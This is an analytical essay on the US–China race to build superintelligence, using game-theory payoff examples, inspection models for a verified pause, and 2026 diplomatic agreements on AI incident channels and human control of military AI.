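Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might decide whether to build superintelligence. Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They should go ahead if they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, but not if they consider it less than half as bad.

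A fuller calculation includes the chance of winning. Let d be the chance of a disaster and p the chance that your side wins if there is no disaster. With the basic race model's payoffs, in which a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, the expected value is

(1 − d)(1 − e(1 − p)).

Suppose that if both sides hold back, p is 0.5 and d is 0.1. If one side races, its p rises to 0.7, but d rises to 0.2. When e is 1, racing is better, with an expected value of 0.56 against 0.45 for restraint. When e is 0.3, restraint is better, with 0.765 against 0.728 for racing. The two are equal when e is about 0.48. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that someone can dislike a rival's values a good deal and still have no reason to race.

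If the rival responds by racing too, p goes back to 0.5 while d stays at 0.2 or rises. Racing is then worth at most 0.40, even when e is 1, which is less than the 0.45 from mutual restraint. Racing therefore makes sense only if the chance of such a response is below 69% when e is 1, or below 27% when e is 0.6.

Racing is also worth less if it endangers democracy at home. Suppose e is 1, the rival does not respond, and there is a one in five chance that winning by racing produces a dictatorship at home as bad as the rival's. The value of racing then falls from 0.56 to 0.448, slightly below that of restraint.

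If the rival will race anyway, holding back looks much worse. The table gives A's expected value, assuming a second racer adds no danger.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back (e = 1)** | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| **A races (e = 1)** | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| **A holds back (e = 0.3)** | 0.765 | 0.632 |
| **A races (e = 0.3)** | 0.728 | 0.680 |

When e is 1 for A, A should race whatever B does, and if e is also 1 for B, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When e is 0.3 for both, it is an assurance game, and A should hold back if it is more than 56% confident that B will too. A larger gap in values can therefore make reassurance ineffective.

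Critics of racing differ on how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. By the earlier formula, L/(L + G), a government should hold back if it is more than 11% confident that its rival will too.

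Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use different payoffs to allow for the dangers of racing and doubts about decisive power: 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a government with these payoffs gains nothing by holding back when its rival does (G is zero) and loses something by holding back when its rival races, so it should race unless it is completely certain that its rival will hold back. Their argument is stronger if cooperation brings gains of its own, as they think it would. If joint safety research raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, 50% confidence that the rival will hold back would be enough to justify restraint.

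### How much does speed add to the danger?

Supporters of racing sometimes argue that it adds little to the danger, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to make them safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. They also list dangers that would remain even if AI did what its owners wanted, including misuse, a preventive war, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Governments need time to deal with these dangers, and better models would not give them that time.

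Amodei was once more sympathetic to the view that slowing down was pointless. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. But in September he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

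A country can also improve its chance of winning without speeding up. If chip controls raised p from 0.5 to 0.6 and left d at 0.1, they would be worth 0.54 when e is 1, almost as much as racing. When e is 0.3, they would be worth 0.792, more than either racing or simple restraint. These values assume that China doesn't respond to the controls by racing harder. Controls may have a large effect. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic's May paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

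### How fear of a rival's values speeds up the race

Suppose A thinks B's victory would be as bad as a disaster (e = 1), while B would mind A's victory much less (e = 0.3). B would hold back if it expected A to do the same. But B knows how A feels, so it expects A to race, and it races too. Both do worse than they would under mutual restraint, with A getting 0.40 instead of 0.45 and B getting 0.68 instead of 0.765. A's opinion of B's values is enough to start the race, even if that opinion is wrong.

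Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't believe that China is racing now, but they think the belief in a race with China could start one. Paul Triolo argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, that winner-takes-all thinking in Washington also makes a conflict more likely, perhaps over Taiwan.

What Americans say they would do after winning matters as much as what they say about China. Amodei wrote in 2024 that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991". He meant a lasting advantage for democracies, but the Soviet Union collapsed that year, and Chinese leaders could easily read the phrase as a plan to remove them. Aschenbrenner's offer to leave China's government alone would not reassure them much, because nobody could hold America to it once it was completely dominant. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume America could reach superintelligence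 without China starting a war first, and could then frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it with tolerable losses.

Chinese officials dismissed the plan in Amodei's September essay as a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Party newspaper, called it an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in AI. China wants the chips that Amodei wants to deny it, so it would probably have objected however politely he worded the plan.

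Some people who agree with Amodei about policy still think his language does harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports export controls but does not think an aggressively adversarial framing leads to good outcomes. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, suggests talking about what both countries stand to lose. The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. If that holds for AI, a leader who stresses the gap in values to win support for strong defences may later find it harder to win support for an agreement.

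### What if the gap is real?

A gap in values can be real even if talking about it makes the race worse. If China would use superintelligence to make its dictatorship permanent and extend it abroad, and if it will race whatever America does, then an America that holds back alone gets the worst result in the table. Once AI was building better AI, a country that had fallen behind might never catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain its opponent will race. Bauschard, who is sceptical of much of Amodei's argument, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues.

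This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weak one against most safety measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety campaigners are asking for would affect the race by only 1 or 2%, in a race that America started with about ten times as much computing power as China. Suppose a rule lowers p from 0.50 to 0.49. Even if e is 1, the rule is worth having as long as it cuts the risk of disaster from 10% to about 8%.

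Some measures make sense however bad the rival's values are. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries should likewise share methods of controlling AI, since no country gains when its rival loses control. AI is a harder case, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to the rival's army.

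A government that fears its rival's victory could also try to prevent it without winning the race itself. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but would not last, because better algorithms will eventually let developers manage without huge data centres that are easy to target. They also warn that if cyberattacks stopped working, countries could threaten each other only with missiles.

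Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, Kumari reports. That lead is less than a year, and he wants a delay of a year or two. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow American companies closely. Even that is barely longer than the shortest delay he wants, and using all of it would leave America with no lead. For America to slow down that long and still be ahead at the end, China would have to slow down as well.

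## Can the United States and China restrain AI without shared values?

The United States and China reached some agreements on AI in 2026 without their political systems becoming more alike. They agreed to talk about its dangers, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to an American official, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has agreed to slow down AI development.

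### The dialogue and the incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials first met in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides.

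A few days later Xi visited Washington, and the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, but the White House did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). It is also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

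In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether those talks took place.

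### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military AI. China may have agreed to less than Bessent described.

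Even Bessent's version leaves the degree of human control unclear. It could require a commander to confirm every strike or only to approve the whole operation, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is easier to keep without inspections than a broader one. A government that let software launch its missiles would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake, so it has good reason to keep humans in control whatever its rival does.

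In other military decisions, however, the side that removes humans may be able to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In September the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If each army would gain by automating while the other did not, the Shenzhen understanding is a prisoner's dilemma. It is also very hard for an outsider to inspect the software that determines whether a human must approve a strike.

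### What neither side will give up

Before the September summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen, he said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations", but not rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd reports. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

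Xi has spoken more about human control, but China has not offered to slow down either. When the foreign ministry announced the talks in May, it said the two countries needed to promote AI's development as well as improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States has kept tightening its chip controls, and Bessent says it must stay ahead because Chinese models are dangerous.

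The two governments describe the purpose of the talks differently. Bessent says they should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Chinese officials talk more about benefits to humanity and stable relations. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found a similar difference in the earlier official talks. China seemed to treat those partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while American security officials and diplomats focused on managing risks.

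These purposes are compatible, so the two sides can keep meeting without agreeing on them. But if China values the talks mainly for the sake of the relationship, it can stop them to show displeasure about something else. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

### How long could a verified pause last?

A pause in development would be much harder to agree on than a hotline, because each side could gain by secretly carrying on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

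In Gan's main example, the follower at first gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gains less from them as it closes the gap, so if the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, not six. The leader could therefore pause alone for up to a year without losing its lead, but for a longer pause it would need the follower to pause too.

The table shows what each country gets, with the leader's result first.

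| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one gets ahead by advancing alone. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

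Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Now suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a secret advance in time for the other side to respond. If they catch it, the other side restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1. If they don't, the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

3.2 − 2.2q ≤ 2.5,

so q must be at least 32%. Inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, although a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

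The time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months. A follower that began cheating later would therefore catch up sooner, and inspectors would have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of detecting it in time.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must find cheating | Value of the pause after paying for inspections |
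|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| **12** | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| **18** | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

The countries will stop paying for inspections after 18.9 months, when the pause becomes worth less than a race, which is worth 1. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months. If they cost twice as much, it cannot begin. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement could last only 10.9 months. The two countries could extend it from 18.9 to 25.5 months by also promising, and verifying, that the follower would do as much safety research as the leader.

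A long pause could be worthwhile. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% risk of disaster, and a two-year joint pause lowers it to 7%. But this assumes that the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after the same pause is 79%.

These dates are not forecasts. The payoff table assumes a 40% risk of disaster in a race, half the risk in the simulations. At the simulated risk, the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart the race, so it could not deter cheating. The agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race less dangerous. Gan also assumes that inspections cost only money, leaving out the risk to military secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman. In the AI Futures Project's own proposal, Plan A, the United States and China pause for five years.

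### Alike in capability, or alike in values?

Rivals that are closer in capability are harder to hold to a pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Such an agreement could not start at the standard inspection cost, but it could if inspections cost half as much.

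Policies that keep China behind could therefore make a later pause easier to enforce. In Gan's simulations, halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower lengthens its catch-up time by almost three months. But the same policies could make China more afraid of losing, and so less willing to pause at all.

Gan does not model similarity in values, but it can be added, as with Tan's players, by assuming that each country values its rival's control f times as much as its own. If f is 0.1, inspectors need only a 25% chance of catching a cheat in time, and the agreement lasts about 28 months instead of 18.9.

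More friendliness does not always help, however. If f is 0.3, a country still gains slightly by cheating if nobody responds, but a country that caught its rival cheating would get 1.56 by waiting and only 1.36 by restarting. Its threat to restart would not be credible, so inspections would no longer deter cheating. Once f is above 0.39, neither side wants to cheat. The exact thresholds depend on Gan's invented payoffs, but deterrence can fail this way under other payoffs too, because a country that finds its rival's victory tolerable has less reason to risk a disaster to prevent it, and the rival knows this.

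### Showing restraint without an agreement

A government can also try to reassure its rival unilaterally. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. The United States would not have to slow its AI development to do this. The main aim is to make a rival less likely to start a war to stop American AI, but a less frightened rival might also develop its own AI less recklessly.

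Complete reassurance may not be necessary. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country decisive power, a 60% chance that America will get it first if it exists, and a 40% chance that America would then use it to destroy their government. Together, these make a 12% chance of destruction. If American actions halved the last estimate to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 6%, which might be too low to justify a war. (The percentages are invented.)

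Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first is that the gain from breaking a promise could be so large that no ordinary sacrifice would deter a dishonest government. If it thought it had a 20% chance of gaining power worth 1,000, for example, it would give up as much as 200 to look harmless in the meantime. The second is that a sacrifice large enough to rule out such a bluff might also be too great for an honest American government.

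The other obstacle is that governments change. A sincere president may still be unable to guarantee what his successor would do, or even what he himself would do with so much power. American voters also might not hold a president to a promise to China if breaking it made America stronger.

The most reliable measures would therefore make an attack impossible rather than expensive. Patell and Guest call these foreclosure guarantees, but admit that some of the most effective mechanisms depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They also consider simpler steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A rival would struggle to check that the American army used the same version, so even restraint without an agreement needs some way to verify it.

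So far American leaders have mostly signaled the opposite. A day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump repeated at the White House that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

### Paying a rival not to gamble

Laggards in a technology race are most dangerous when they dread losing and gamble on a technology they don't understand. To prevent this, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager propose in *The IAEA Solution* (2022) that the leader share some of its knowledge if the laggard gives up the risky technology. They named the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency because countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology.

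A simple example shows why both sides might accept. Suppose each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If the laggard gambles, there is a 30% chance of disaster, and otherwise it wins a fifth of the time. The laggard's expected payoff is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14, and the leader's is 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. If the laggard stops, the leader can be more careful, and the risk falls to 5%. The leader can then offer the laggard part of the prize, perhaps in medicines and industrial software. Any offer between 15% and 41% of the prize leaves both better off, even if each still considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

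Some of that knowledge might also help the laggard to race, just as a reactor that Canada had supplied to India for peaceful use produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test. If the knowledge doubled the laggard's chance of winning to 40%, the laggard would want at least 29% of the prize to keep its promise. If it raised the chance to 60%, the laggard would want 44%, more than the leader would be willing to give.

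American companies could avoid this problem by keeping the weights and letting Chinese hospitals and factories use the models on American servers. But China would then depend on the US government, which cut off even its allies in June 2026. China would also have to accept second place, which is hard for a government that wants to lead. A shared danger can make the exchange worthwhile even for enemies, but they still need to agree on which of them gives up the race.

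### What have the expert dialogues achieved?

American and Chinese experts have discussed AI since well before the current official talks. Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and security in 2019, and in 2024 they published a joint glossary of AI terms. In March 2024, leading scientists from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Neither government has made these limits binding.

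The experts mostly recommend that the two countries start with easier problems. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises the two governments to share ways of handling narrow technical risks, and to leave red lines until they have built some trust. Tsinghua CISS suggests beginning with misuse by criminals and terrorists, such as AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons. Participants in an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy agreed that AI brings risks no country can deal with alone, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026).

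It is hard to show that any of this changed what governments do. The most likely example is the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, since experts on both sides had discussed the danger for years. But America, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so the main change was that China joined them, and there is no public evidence that China had planned to let AI launch its missiles. The official agenda for 2026, which includes exchanging testing methods, also resembles the experts' advice, but officials could easily have thought of it themselves.

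A shared vocabulary helps only if the words are precise. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" after the Shenzhen meeting. Agreeing on what counts as an "incident" would be more useful, because officials will have little time to argue about definitions once one has begun.

### Are talks without inspections worth having?

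Sceptics argue that agreements nobody can check restrain only honest governments. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme, and an AI programme would be easier to hide than a biological weapons plant. Talks can also make a government less watchful or help its rival learn its weaknesses. Gan's model supports the sceptics on a pause, and their argument also applies to the Shenzhen understanding wherever automation gives an army an advantage.

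A hotline also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. An AI channel could fail the same way when the two governments are angriest with each other.

These objections are strong against an unverified pause but weaker against warnings about incidents, because both governments may gain from giving and receiving such warnings. Tsinghua CISS warns that one side could mistake an AI cyber incident for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent attacks Chinese banks, and Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the American government sent it. They would learn almost nothing from a denial afterwards, since a guilty government would deny it too.

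A warning before the attack is more convincing, because the sender gives up surprise. If an innocent American government would send such a warning half the time and a guilty one only 5% of the time, receiving it should lower the Chinese officials' suspicion from 40% to about 6%. They only need to know that a guilty government would hurt its own chances by sending the warning, even if they don't share American values or trust American officials in general.

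Sharing safety tests requires even less trust. If American researchers share a good way to test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, Chinese developers can try it on their own models and see whether it works. Americans are safer if those developers then fix the problems they find. Some tests would have to stay secret because they reveal methods of attack, and a developer that doesn't care about the danger can ignore the rest. Shared tests would not slow the race, but they could give inspectors something to check if the two governments ever agreed to a pause.

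Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The two leaders could use that meeting to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to put the Shenzhen understanding in writing, neither of which requires inspections.
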